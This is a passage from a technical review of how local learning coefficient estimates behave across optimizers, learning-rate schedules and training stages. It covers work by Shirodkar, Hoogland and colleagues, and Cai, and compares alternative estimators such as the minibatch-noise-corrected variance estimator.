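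Shirodkar applied this method and SGLD to small transformers that had learned addition modulo 113. The sampler varied the weights of only one block at a time, either the attention block or the MLP (the part of the transformer that processes each position separately). The table gives the medians over three seeds for five of the seven optimizers. The Muon optimizer orthogonalizes its updates to weight matrices, and weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The "curvature count" is a separate estimate that Shirodkar calculated from the Fisher information.

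| Optimizer | Order k of the measured direction | MLP: LLC estimate | MLP: curvature count | Attention: LLC estimate | Attention: curvature count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 3.0 | 756 | 65 | 624 | 191 |
| AdamW | 3.0 | 23 | 20 | 352 | 140 |
| AdamW, matched settings | 3.0 | 55 | 12 | 634 | 198 |
| Muon | 1.9 | 17 | 9 | 175 | 22 |
| Muon with weight decay | 2.0 | 27 | 6 | 146 | 14 |

SGD and AdamW both give an order of 3, but the LLC estimate for the MLP block is 33 times as high with SGD. The estimates can differ even though the orders match because the order describes a single direction, which adds only 1/6 to the block's total. The estimate also depends on how many other directions are degenerate and how steep the rest are.

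Shirodkar attributes the gap to SGD's "dense weight-decay-free posterior", in contrast to the more compressed network that AdamW produces. That would be a real difference between the solutions, but weight decay might cause it rather than the optimizer itself. The two Muon runs don't support a simple version of this explanation, since adding weight decay raised the MLP estimate from 17 to 27. With matched settings, the gap between SGD and AdamW shrinks to a factor of 14 in the MLP block and disappears in the attention block. The thirtyfold gap is therefore not enough to conclude that SGD generally finds much less degenerate networks than AdamW.

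The curvature count helps to explain the ranking. For each direction with curvature a, as approximated by the Fisher information, it adds

(1/2) · a/(a + 0.1)

The curvature count equals the quadratic model's prediction for the LLC estimate at a minimum when γ/t is 0.1. Although it ignores displacement and any structure beyond the second derivative, its rank correlation with the sampled estimate across all seven optimizers was 0.82 for the MLP block and 0.79 for the attention block. A count that gave all used directions equal weight had a rank correlation of only 0.29. Differences in curvature could therefore account for much of the ranking, but seven optimizers are a small sample. These differences don't account for the size of the gap between SGD and AdamW, because SGD's curvature count in the MLP block is only about three times AdamW's.

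A comparison between optimizers can also be biased if the sampler fails more often for some of them. Shirodkar had to drop seven of a separate set of 18 checkpoints because their LLC estimates were negative or their chains had not converged. These included the only AdamW checkpoint and most of the ordinary Muon checkpoints. No single sampler configuration worked for all the checkpoints, so Shirodkar chose the step size and γ separately for each one, which makes even the remaining estimates harder to compare. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses LLC estimates more cautiously, only to follow a single model through training with fixed sampler settings.

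Gradient noise can also affect degeneracy itself. Shirodkar trained a small network to copy a simpler one, using many more hidden units than the task needed. With noise-free targets, SGD, Adam, AdamW and RMSProp all produced a degenerate direction of order 3. When Shirodkar added noise to the targets, SGD kept this direction at every noise level, but AdamW lost it because the spare units started to fit the noise. On noisy data, estimates can therefore differ between optimizers because of the solutions they reach as well as the checkpoint's displacement.

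### A schedule can reverse the ranking

Most of these comparisons give little information about what happens after the learning rate decays. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) compares optimizers with and without a schedule, but it uses adaptive sharpness instead of the LLC. Adaptive sharpness measures how much the loss rises when one perturbs the weights in proportion to their size.

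| Optimizer | Adaptive sharpness, fixed learning rate | Adaptive sharpness, with the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2.06 | 0.32 |
| Adam | 1.93 | 0.56 |
| Muon | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Muon gave the flattest networks by this measure at a fixed learning rate, but the sharpest with the schedule. The schedule raised SGD's validation accuracy from 0.80 to 0.92, so the runs at a fixed rate may have been further from a good solution. LLC estimates also depend on how much the loss rises around a checkpoint, so a ranking of optimizers by LLC at a constant learning rate could change similarly once the rate decays.

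## Estimates followed along a training run

The schedule can cause a bend in the curve of LLC estimates only if the learning rate changes during the run. The bend may then come from displacement, provided that displacement would shift the estimates in the right direction and by enough. Lowering an estimate by 10, for example, takes an excess loss of at least 10/t, where t is the sampling scale.

Hoogland and colleagues followed estimates through the training of a small language model and a transformer that learned linear regression. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* covers a family of similar regression models, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* covers an agent that learned to find a goal on a grid. The table gives the schedule and sampling scale for each, with t calculated from the published sampler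 settings.

| Network | Learning rate | t | Excess loss needed to lower the estimate by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Constant at 0.001 | 22 | 0.46 (cross-entropy) |
| Regression transformer | Rises linearly to 0.003 at step 250,000, then falls linearly until step 500,000 | 67 | 0.15 (squared error) |
| Family of regression transformers | Rises linearly to 0.003 at step 50,000, then stays constant until step 150,000 | 30 | 0.33 (squared error) |
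| Grid agent | Constant at 0.00005 | 1,000 | 0.01 (regret) |

### Ten stages in two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues' language model has two attention layers, no MLP blocks and 3.4 million parameters. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their regression model has 52,000 parameters. Each input is a sequence of examples generated by a linear rule with four hidden coefficients, plus noise. The rule changes between sequences, so the model has to infer it from earlier examples in the same sequence, an ability known as in-context learning.

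Researchers can divide a training run into stages by fitting a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and calculating its slope against the logarithm of the training step. A stage ends at a plateau, where the slope is zero or nearly zero. The procedure finds these boundaries automatically, but they depend on the researchers' choices about checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for a near-zero slope and the use of logarithmic time.

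Hoogland and colleagues then looked for changes in each model's behaviour and internal structure during each stage. In the table, LM is the language model and LR is the regression model. The learning rates for LR are based on the assumption that the schedule starts and ends near zero.

| Stage | Steps | What changes | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Learns to predict each token from the one before it | 0.001 |
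| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Starts to use token positions and learns common short sequences | 0.001 |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Forms attention heads that look at the previous token | 0.001 |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it | 0.001 |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | 0.001 |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns to predict zero, the best guess without context | Near zero |
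| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples | Rises to about 0.0005 |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Many weights in the last normalization layer shrink to zero | Rises to about 0.0015 |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The shrinkage spreads to earlier layers | Peaks at 0.003, then falls to about 0.0022 |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | No significant change found | Falls to near zero |

The LLC estimate rises in LR1 and LR2 and falls in LM3, LR3 and LR4. The falls are surprising because theories of learning in stages mostly describe networks that become more complex. Hoogland and colleagues say that explaining the falls is an open problem.

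The structural measures don't use the sampler. For example, at the end of LM1 the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible from the current token alone. Removing its position information barely changed the loss until then, but increased it afterwards. Some changes began before the stage in which they became visible. The heads that later formed the induction circuit started to read each other's outputs during LM2, before their attention patterns had changed.

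Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the data. The first four language stages appeared in every run, and the regression curves barely differed. The language curves differed more late in training, where LM5 split into further stages in three of the five runs. They draw no conclusions from these splits because the estimates are noisy there.

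The estimate for a one-layer version of the language model decreased from step 400 to step 900, and the reason was not investigated. One boundary in this model had no known cause, but the one at step 900 coincided with the same changes in behaviour as in the two-layer model.

### Do the boundaries follow the schedule?

None of the eight boundaries between stages falls at a change in the schedule. The language model's learning rate was constant. The regression model's learning rate peaked at step 250,000, in the middle of stage LR4 and 70,000 steps before the nearest boundary.

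That settles the question for the language model but not for the regression model, whose learning rate changed at every step. A steadily rising rate can push the estimate down for a long time without a visible bend at any step. The agreement between seeds doesn't rule out an effect of the schedule, because all the runs had the same schedule and a plateau caused by it would appear at about the same step in each.

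The estimate falls in LR3, which is the direction expected from displacement. The learning rate rose about sixfold between steps 40,000 and 250,000, which should have moved the weights further up the valley walls and lowered the estimate. LR4 continues for 70,000 steps after the learning rate peaks, when displacement should have pushed the estimate back up.

But displacement is probably too weak to explain a large fall. Lowering the estimate by 10 would require the excess loss to grow by 0.15, which is more than the variance of the noise in the data (0.125). Hoogland and colleagues describe the fall over these stages as striking and report that repeating the sampling with different seeds changed the estimates by only about 4 on average. A large part of the fall must therefore have another cause.

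Curvature could also explain the decline, since a higher learning rate limits how steep the valley can be. With γ also at about 67, a direction needs a curvature of 1 to make half its full contribution to the estimate. Hoogland and colleagues measured both the largest curvature and the sum of all curvatures during the regression run. Both fell in the first part of LR3 but started to rise at about step 120,000, while the LLC estimate kept falling through LR4. Steep directions dominate both measures, so directions of moderate curvature could still have become flatter. But the steepest directions were getting steeper, which makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to the stability limit.

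The shrinking normalization weights suggest that the network really became more degenerate. A normalization layer multiplies each of its outputs by a learned weight. If that weight is zero, the corresponding weights in the next layer no longer multiply a varying input, so many combinations of values give the same function. The normalization weights shrank without weight decay or any other explicit penalty on large weights. But the argument requires weights of exactly zero, and Hoogland and colleagues don't know how much of the fall it explains.

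The rising learning rate could have caused the shrinkage. In that case, the schedule would have changed the solution as well as the checkpoint's position, and the fall in the estimate would be partly real. One could test this by training the same model at several constant rates and comparing when the weights collapse.

The second half of the regression run is also a decay phase, the only one in these four settings. Based on displacement, the estimate should rise there if nothing else changes. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant changes in structure or behaviour during LR5, so it seems a good place to test this. But an excess loss of 0.02 at the peak rate would produce a rise of at most 1.3, too small to distinguish from the sampler's variation. A test on these checkpoints would need a larger t or far more sampling. It would also need a new calibration, because Hoogland and colleagues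 tuned the sampler mainly on the final checkpoint, where the learning rate had already fallen.

### Displacement and curvature in the language model

In the language model, displacement would have to change while the learning rate stayed constant. This can happen if the gradient noise changes, for instance because the model becomes more certain about some tokens. But each one-unit fall in the LM3 estimate would require another 0.046 of excess loss. A fall of 10 would require 0.46, which would be obvious on the loss curve unless the valley floor happened to drop by about as much over the same 2,000 steps.

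Displacement is also unlikely to explain the noisy estimates in LM5. If the excess loss were similar to that of Liu and colleagues' GPT-2 (0.066), a 4% variation between checkpoints would change the estimate by less than 0.1. Sampling error is a more plausible cause. To reduce it, Hoogland and colleagues used the same random noise and sequence of minibatches at every checkpoint, which made the curves smoother but didn't change their overall shape.

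Changes in curvature are a more serious problem for this model. The paper's text gives γ = 100 for the sampler, but its table of settings lists 200. Even at the lower value, the pull toward the checkpoint halves the contribution to the estimate of any direction with a curvature of 4.6. A thousand directions with a curvature of 1 contribute about 89 in total, or about 151 if their curvature doubles. The LLC would be 500 in both cases.

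A stage boundary in the language model could therefore mark a point where moderately curved directions stopped getting steeper, while the degeneracy, and so the LLC, stayed the same. The loss landscape around the weights would still have changed, and that change could well coincide with a new circuit.

Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC estimates with curvature only in the regression model. There, the curvature measures detected one of the four stage boundaries and sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the LLC estimates. This is good evidence that the LLC curve contains information that the usual curvature measures miss. It doesn't show that the extra information is about degeneracy, because the LLC estimator also gives moderately curved directions much more weight than either curvature measure does.

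### The case for estimates away from a minimum

Hoogland and colleagues defend these estimates partly on empirical grounds. Lau and colleagues recovered the correct coefficients for networks that SGD had brought close to a minimum. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* then reported sensible values throughout training, and estimates for the two transformers were stable under strong localization. If the estimates reflected only artefacts of the checkpoint's position, they would be unlikely to change just when a language model forms induction heads, and to do so in every new run.

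One conjecture about why this works is that the checkpoint may be a critical point of some function other than the loss. This function would change slowly as training continues, and the weights would stay close to equilibrium with it. Hoogland and colleagues compare this to ideas in developmental biology, where an organism can be stable at each stage while the forces that shape it keep changing. If this is right, the estimator would return a valid LLC, but for this other function.

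Subtracting the local slope from the loss gives such a function for any checkpoint. On a gently sloping valley floor, this levels the floor and keeps the same walls, and under strong localization an estimate for the new function is close to the one for the original loss. This makes the conjecture plausible. But every point is a critical point of some function, so explaining the estimates requires identifying that function without using the checkpoint to define it.

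One way to do this is to use Chen and Murfet's idea that estimates describe a simplified data distribution. At the end of LM1, the language model has nearly learned the best predictions from the current token alone, so it may be close to a minimum of the loss for an imaginary language in which each token depends only on the previous one. One could test this by generating text from such a language, measuring the gradient on it at step 900 and comparing the two LLC estimates.

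The estimates' stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because a strong pull keeps them stable even on a steep slope. The small t in these experiments probably did more to limit the effect of displacement in the steep directions. In the quadratic model with a very strong pull, a direction contributes negatively once its excess loss exceeds 1/(4t), which is 0.011 at t = 22 but only 0.00005 at t = 4,600.

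The agreement with structural measures is better evidence, though some of it could be coincidence. Hoogland and colleagues found the stages first and then searched for changes that matched them, and they found none for LM5 or LR5. A new circuit can also change the loss, the gradient noise and the curvature at once. The timing therefore shows that the curve responds to something real in the network, but not which property of the landscape it responds to. Hoogland and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between degeneracy and structure.

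### Regression models with a shared schedule

It is easier to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the solution when several networks are trained on the same schedule, as in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each model has 2.65 million parameters and learns regression from sequences whose rules come from a fixed list of M tasks. A model can do well by memorizing the list or by using ridge regression, a general method that also works for new tasks but is slightly less accurate on the listed ones. For M between about 16 and 128, the models first approached ridge regression and then switched to memorizing.

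All the runs started from the same weights and followed the same learning rate schedule, so the schedule alone can't explain why two curves differ at the same step. The runs may still differ in gradient noise because their data differ.

Most of the LLC curves looked like the curve for unlimited tasks, with an early plateau and a decline later in training. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the estimate also spiked around the step where the model performed best on new tasks. The paper interprets the spike as the model's change from a simple general solution to a more complex memorizing one.

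Displacement can't explain these spikes, because it lowers the estimate. The model was best at new tasks at step 2,570 with 16 tasks and at step 3,300 with 46 tasks. At those steps the learning rate was only about 0.0002 and still rising, so displacement from gradient noise should have been growing and lowering the estimate further. The spikes could still reflect increased curvature, or the end of an early period in which the weights were far from any valley floor. But the learning rate can't easily explain them, and the curve for unlimited tasks has no such spike.

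For the larger intermediate values of M, the spike was smaller or missing. The paper suggests that the general decline in the estimates may hide it. With 64 to 256 tasks, the models performed best on new tasks between steps 9,200 and 29,700, close to or during this decline. At least part of the decline therefore seems to have happened while the learning rate was still rising, when displacement would also lower the estimate. At t = 30, however, lowering the estimate by 10 would take an additional squared error of 0.33, so displacement again looks too weak to explain a large drop.

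The paper's main comparison uses only the weights from the end of training. The final estimate rose with M for the models that memorized their tasks, then levelled off above 32 tasks. This supports the explanation that a longer list of tasks needs a more complex solution. But the schedule had no decay phase, so all these checkpoints were taken at the peak learning rate of 0.003. Displacement may have lowered all the estimates, and by different amounts if the gradient noise depended on M.

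The sampler may have introduced another difference. According to the paper, the chains for the final checkpoints of the models with few tasks had not fully converged. If their losses were still rising, the estimates for these models are too low, which would exaggerate the increase with M. The chains are also so short that a direction with a curvature of about 0.14 adds only half its full contribution to the estimate.

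### A transition with a known change in the LLC

The solutions of the toy model of superposition look like regular polygons, with one corner for each feature the network represents. During SGD training, the loss stays level for a while, drops suddenly and levels off again. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, the LLC estimate also moves in steps, jumping up whenever the loss drops.

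When a five-sided solution becomes six-sided, the loss falls from 0.069 to 0.048 and the exact LLC rises from 7 to 8.5. The network has started to use another feature. This fixes two weights and a bias that had been free to vary, and each of these three parameters adds 1/2 to the LLC.

Displacement alone could produce a jump of the same sign and size. If t is about 587 and the estimator uses the loss on this scale, the estimate rises by 1.5 when the excess loss falls by 0.0026, about an eighth of the drop in loss between the two solutions. A researcher who saw only the training curve couldn't tell whether a jump of 1.5 came from the new feature or from a small change in position.

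The estimates at the critical points (7.7 and 9.0) involve no displacement and differ by about the right amount, so the upward step during training reflects a real difference between those points. The shape of the curve during the transition is less reliable, because a checkpoint between two plateaus is on a slope, which lowers the estimate just before the jump and can make the jump look larger.

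### An agent trained at a constant learning rate

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* reports a similar staircase in a much larger network. A simulated mouse must reach cheese on an open 11-by-11 grid. The cheese is in the top-left corner in some episodes and can be anywhere in the rest. The network's loss is its regret, the difference between the best possible average reward and the average reward the network gets.

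The agent usually learned in three phases. At first it moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese, wherever the cheese was. Over 25 runs with different seeds, the mean LLC estimate was 28 (standard deviation 6) in the first phase, 126 (47) in the second and 329 (85) in the third.

The learning rate was constant, so the schedule can't have caused the transitions. Their timing depended on the task. A simple formula based on two task settings accounted for 99% of the variation in how long the agent took to move from the first phase to the second. The settings were the share of episodes in which the cheese could be anywhere and the agent's horizon, a measure of how far ahead rewards still count. For a share of one half, the formula predicts about 670 training steps at a horizon of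 33 and about 1,670 at a horizon of 100.

Displacement could still matter because t is 1,000. For it to explain the rise from 28 to 126, the excess regret would have to fall by about 0.1, and for the rise to 329, by a further 0.2. These are large falls when the reward for an episode is at most 1, but the regret does fall at each transition, so their size alone doesn't rule out displacement.

But if the sampler always reached the floor of the final solution, each extra 0.01 of regret at the checkpoint would lower the estimate by 10, and the average estimates for the three phases would lie on a straight line when plotted against regret. The paper tested for a straight line in the 23 runs that had all three phases and rejected it (p ≈ 0.0001), which rules out the simplest version of the explanation. A more complicated version could still be true, because the strong pull toward the checkpoint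 (γ = 200) can change how much of the excess regret affects the estimate.

A second test gives stronger evidence. The researchers repeated the estimates using only episodes with the cheese in the top-left corner, where the policies of the second and third phases both have zero regret. Because regret can't be negative, neither policy has appreciable excess loss, and displacement should have almost no effect. Yet the transition often still appeared as a spike or a sudden change in the slope of the curve. The estimates were much noisier than before, and a network that only approximates the ideal policy has a little regret left. Still, displacement is unlikely to explain a change that persists after the difference in regret has disappeared.

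In the second half of the third phase, the estimate slowly fell while the regret hardly changed. The paper attributes this to SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. Growing confidence could produce the same decline by reducing the curvature, as in the image classifiers. The total size of the weights increased throughout training in all 25 runs, which fits growing confidence but doesn't prove it. Displacement could lower the estimate only if there were extra regret, so it is the least likely of the three explanations.

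### When the expected jump doesn't appear

An experiment described on a web forum in 2026 gives some reasons to doubt that changes in the LLC curve are enough to find new circuits. It tested the superposition model for a sudden increase in the effective number of dimensions the weights use, from about 1.81 to 2.00. Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings but different seeds showed a plateau followed by a clear jump. When the jump occurred, the LLC estimate was higher there than at randomly chosen points in the same run.

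The experiment also varied the sparsity of the data, meaning how often each feature is absent. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network represented only two features and didn't go through the transition, but the LLC estimate drifted about three times as much over training as at 0.7, where the transition can occur. So a large overall change in the estimate doesn't by itself show that a circuit has formed.

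This doesn't contradict the staircase curves. The transition happened in only a quarter of the runs, but that mostly reflects how often training takes that path, and the estimate did respond when the transition happened. The network at a sparsity of 0.3 also still has to learn two features from random weights, which can change the true LLC.

The threefold difference could also partly reflect how often each feature is present, which is 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% at 0.7. At the lower sparsity, the same error in the weights affects more than twice as many inputs, so both the excess loss and the curvature can be more than twice as large. With the same sampler settings, the estimate could then drift much more even if the degeneracy changed by the same amount. The write-up doesn't give the learning rate, the schedule or the sampler settings, so it's impossible to tell how much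 of the drift this explains.

The experiment is most useful as a warning against relying on single runs. If only one seed in four shows the expected transition, a curve from one successful run is weak evidence of what usually happens. The features also emerged at around step 700, much earlier than the jump in dimensions, and the LLC estimate changed with the jump. A researcher who had measured only when the features emerged could easily have linked the change in the estimate to that event.

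## Ways to separate the checkpoint's position from the landscape around it

The standard estimator subtracts the checkpoint's own loss from the sampler's average loss, so a checkpoint high on the valley wall gets a low estimate. One remedy is to subtract a different reference loss. Cai tried this on small networks that classify MNIST digits, and the choice of reference loss determined whether the curve of estimates rose or fell.

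### The reference loss can reverse the trend

Cai trained five networks for 100 epochs with plain SGD at a constant learning rate of 0.01. At each checkpoint, Cai ran five chains of 100,000 steps to sample the surrounding weights, with t = 10,000, and calculated the estimate from the same chains with three reference losses. The table shows averages over the five networks, and the path averages in its second row follow from the other figures.

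| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss at the checkpoint | 0.793 | 0.070 | 0.016 |
| Average loss on the sampled path | 0.477 | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Estimate with the checkpoint's loss as reference | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Estimate with the lowest loss on the path as reference | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Estimate with the lowest loss on the final checkpoint's path as reference | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |

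Between epochs 40 and 100, the average loss on the path fell by 0.041. The checkpoint's loss fell by more (0.053), so the gap widened and the usual estimate rose by 121. The lowest loss on the path fell by slightly less than the average, so the estimate that uses it fell by 26.

The lowest loss on the sampler's path is a poor estimate of the loss at the valley floor here. At epoch 40 it was about 0.083, higher than the loss at the checkpoint itself. The sampler's noise raises the loss in thousands of directions at once, and the chain almost never returns to a point where the loss is low in all of them.

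This version mostly measures the spread of the recorded losses. Each chain kept 70,000 steps after burn-in, and at all three epochs the lowest loss was about four standard deviations below the average, roughly where the lowest of 70,000 random draws from a normal distribution would be expected. The decline from 235 to 91 therefore shows that the recorded losses became less variable, and part of that variability was minibatch noise.

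Taking the reference from the final checkpoint causes a different problem. At epoch 1 the networks had not yet done most of their learning, so the estimate of 4,323 includes all of their later progress as if it were complexity.

### An estimator that needs no reference loss

The spread of the losses can itself give an estimate of the LLC. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, proposed the estimator

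λ̂ = t² Var(L)

where Var(L) is the variance of the loss over the sampled weights. (The real log canonical threshold is the statistical name for the learning coefficient.) Adding a constant to every loss leaves the variance unchanged, so it makes no difference how high the valley floor is.

The formula follows from how the average loss changes with t. Near a minimum with loss L₀, the average loss is about L₀ + λ/t, so it falls at the rate λ/t² as t increases. For any distribution of the form exp(−tL) times a fixed prior, the average loss falls at a rate exactly equal to the variance of L, which gives λ = t² Var(L). In a quadratic direction, for example, the variance of the loss is 1/(2t²), so the estimator returns 1/2.

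Watanabe had already proposed a related estimator that measures the average loss at two temperatures and divides the change in loss by the change in 1/t. The floor cancels in this estimator too. Imai shows that it becomes the variance estimator as the two temperatures approach each other, and proves that the variance estimator converges to the right value as the dataset grows. The error shrinks only as 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand examples to a million reduces it by a factor of about 1.4.

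In simulations, Imai fitted a mixture of two bell curves to data drawn from just one, where the exact coefficient is 0.75. The variance estimator averaged 0.835 with 50 examples and 0.764 with 1,000. Its standard deviation was about 0.14 at both sizes. With 1,000 examples, Watanabe's method did about as well when one inverse temperature was twice the other, but its standard deviation was 0.89 when the two differed by only 10%.

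These simulations used a small model and the full dataset at every step. Samplers for neural networks usually use only minibatch losses, and the noise in those losses adds to the variance.

### Correcting for minibatch noise

The estimator multiplies the noise variance by t², so even a little noise can greatly inflate the estimate. If each recorded loss has a noise variance of 0.000001, the estimate at t = 10,000 is too high by 100.

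Cai corrects for this with a method called SIVE, the shift-invariant variance estimator. It measures the noise by evaluating the loss several times at the same weights, where any variation must come from the minibatches:

1. Start a localized SGLD chain from the checkpoint, and choose in advance which steps to keep.
2. At each kept step, draw N fresh minibatches and calculate the loss on each.
3. Store the mean of these N losses and their sample variance s².
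4. Use a separate minibatch for the gradient and take the next SGLD step.
5. At the end, calculate the variance of the stored means, subtract the average of s²/N, and multiply by t².

The subtraction works because averaging N noisy losses leaves a noise variance of σ²/N, and s² is an unbiased estimate of σ². Cai proves that the result is an unbiased estimate of the true variance of the loss along the chain's path, even if the chain hasn't converged. The proof requires the evaluation minibatches to be independent of the ones that drive the chain. It doesn't cover errors in the path itself, such as those from too large a step size.

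To test the method, Cai added artificial noise to two losses whose LLC is 1/2.

| Method | Loss u² | Loss u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss minus the exact floor | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Average loss minus the lowest noisy loss | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Variance without the noise correction | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| SIVE | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The correct variance results at these settings are about 0.55 and 0.42, so SIVE came close in both cases. The noise alone should have added 6.25 to the uncorrected variance, which accounts for nearly all of its error.

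On the MNIST networks, the correction changed the shape of the variance curve. The uncorrected variance fell from 3,084 at epoch 1 to 801 at epoch 40 and 559 at epoch 100. At the same epochs, SIVE fell from 1,385 to 180 and then rose to 228. In all five networks, SIVE reached its minimum between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose 28% to 39% by the end. SIVE rose between epochs 40 and 100 because the noise term fell by 290 while the uncorrected variance fell by only 242.

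SIVE takes a lot of compute. Cai used 512 minibatches of 64 images at every step, or 32,768 image evaluations, when the whole training set has 60,000 images. Evaluating the full training loss instead would take less than twice the compute and leave no minibatch noise to correct. SIVE is more useful for language models, whose datasets are far too large to evaluate in full at every step.

### A slope raises the variance

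The variance estimator still depends on the checkpoint's position, although it needs no reference loss. On a plain slope with gradient g, the usual estimator returns −t²‖g‖²/γ, as derived earlier, and Cai shows that the variance estimator returns +t²‖g‖²/γ. The sampler moves up and down the slope, so its loss varies even though the landscape has no curvature.

In a quadratic direction, Cai's general formula reduces to

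t² Var(L) = ρ²/2 + 2te·ρ(1 − ρ)²

where e is the excess loss and ρ is again the loss's share of the total pull. The bias is positive, but it nearly disappears in steep directions, where ρ is close to 1. There the sampler slides to the bottom of the valley and fluctuates around it in the same way wherever it started. The table applies both estimators to the worked examples from earlier. The steep direction has a curvature of 2 and an excess loss of 0.01, and the gentle one has a curvature of 0.001 and an excess loss of 0.05.

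| Direction | t | γ | Usual estimator | Variance estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 30 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Steep | 4,600 | 1 | −46 | 0.50 |
| Gentle | 30 | 1 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Gentle | 30 | 0.01 | −1.03 | 0.42 |

If the learning rate mainly affects displacement in the steep directions, the variance estimator removes the learning rate's effect well. It removes the effect of changing curvature poorly, because each direction contributes ρ²/2 to the variance estimate instead of the ρ/2 it contributes to the usual one. In the earlier example of 1,000 sharpening directions, the usual estimate rises by 125 and the variance estimate by 156.

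The chain also has to settle first, because if the loss is still falling in the samples one keeps, that drift counts as variance. In Cai's tests on u²v², the smallest step size gave a SIVE result of 4.1, about ten times too high.

To check whether slopes caused the MNIST rebound, Cai calculated the gradient of the full training loss at each checkpoint, subtracted the corresponding linear change from the sampled losses, and repeated the analysis. After this correction, the average change from epoch 40 to epoch 100 was −65 instead of +48, and only two of the five networks still showed a rise. Cai concludes that SIVE describes the loss at a chosen distance from the checkpoint and isn't a pure measure of curvature or an LLC.

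However, this result doesn't prove that the rebound came from a slope. In a steep direction the sampler has already reached the bottom, where the slope is zero, so subtracting the checkpoint's slope adds a tilt. In the quadratic model this adds 2teρ³ to the variance, which would turn the correct 0.50 in the table's second row into more than 90. The error shrinks as the excess loss falls, so it could hide a real rise late in training. It also grows as the pull weakens, which fits Cai's finding that the change was far more negative (about −9,000) when the sampler's range was four times as wide.

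Growth in the network's weights could also explain the rebound. Cai set the width of the sampler's range in proportion to the typical size of the weights, so the pull weakens as they grow. At epoch 40, doubling the width raised SIVE from 180 to 463. At that rate, the whole average rebound would result if the weights grew by a little under a fifth between epochs 40 and 100. Cai's code records the widths, so this would be easy to check.

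### Sweeping t and γ at one checkpoint

Changing the sampler's settings is the least invasive test because it doesn't move the checkpoint. With weak localization, the estimate is about λ − te, where e is the checkpoint's excess loss. A plot of the estimate against t is then roughly a straight line that starts at λ and falls at rate e, or stays flat if the checkpoint is at a minimum.

For this to work, γ should grow in proportion to t. This keeps ρ constant in each quadratic direction as t changes, so curvature contributes the same amount at each t and only the effect of position changes. In the steep example, the estimate is 0.19 at t = 30 with γ = 1, and −0.11 at t = 60 with γ = 2. Extending the line through these two estimates back to t = 0 gives 0.49, close to the correct 0.5. The same calculation removes the effect of a sloping valley floor and of any fixed error in the reference loss.

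Extrapolating to t = 0 magnifies sampling error. If each of the two estimates has an independent error of 4, the result has an error of about 9. Using more values of t reduces this error and shows whether the line is straight, which it may not be. For a degenerate direction such as w⁴, raising t from 30 to 120 with γ/t fixed lowers the contribution from 0.235 to 0.22 without any displacement. If Chen and Murfet are right that a higher t makes the estimator sensitive to finer patterns in the data, the line could also bend upward. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* warns that the effect of temperature is still poorly understood, and that estimates are at best meaningful up to that effect.

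A sweep over γ/t tests whether a difference between two checkpoints comes only from curvature. Lowering γ/t weakens the pull toward the checkpoint and lets shallower directions contribute fully to the estimate, so a difference caused only by curvature should shrink. However, the sampler may leave the region of interest, and the result may not level off at any setting. Cai's SIVE results at epoch 40, for example, went from 65 to 840 over an eightfold range of widths without levelling off.

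### Measuring after a short decay

A researcher can move the checkpoint instead of correcting the estimate. They copy a stable-phase checkpoint, train the copy briefly while lowering its learning rate to zero, and then measure the copy's LLC. The main run continues unchanged.

This removes most of the excess loss in the steep directions but leaves some in the shallow ones. During the branch, the network also keeps learning and its curvature usually rises.

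Topollai and Choromanska used such branches to check whether comparisons made in the stable phase still hold after decay. They took runs of a 100-million-parameter model with different warmup lengths and decayed each over 5,000 steps. The ranking by validation loss mostly stayed the same. Where it changed, runs with longer warmups moved up, mainly at higher peak learning rates. They used one random seed and did not estimate the LLC, but the result suggests that excess loss usually differs too little between related runs to reverse a comparison of their losses. An LLC estimate at a large t is much more sensitive to small differences in excess loss.

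The right branch length depends on the network, and a branch long enough for a language model may be far too short for a classifier. Belloni and colleagues found that their image classifier matched a run with a cosine schedule only when the decay took up at least 35% of all training steps.

### Averaging checkpoints

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints can give a point closer to the valley floor without further training. If the weights bounce from one side of the valley to the other, their average lies near the middle. With k independent checkpoints, the excess loss in a quadratic valley falls to 1/k of its original value. In Liu and colleagues' small GPT-2, averaging 16 checkpoints saved at the peak learning rate would reduce the largest possible shift at t = 4,600 from about 300 to about 19.

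Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *WSM* why averaging checkpoints resembles decaying the learning rate. Each checkpoint equals the starting weights plus all the updates since then, so an early update appears in more of the checkpoints than a late one. An even average of the starting checkpoint and the next three scales the updates between the first and second checkpoints by 3/4, the next group by 1/2 and the last by 1/4, as a linear decay would. A real decay would also change the gradients, because they would be computed at different weights.

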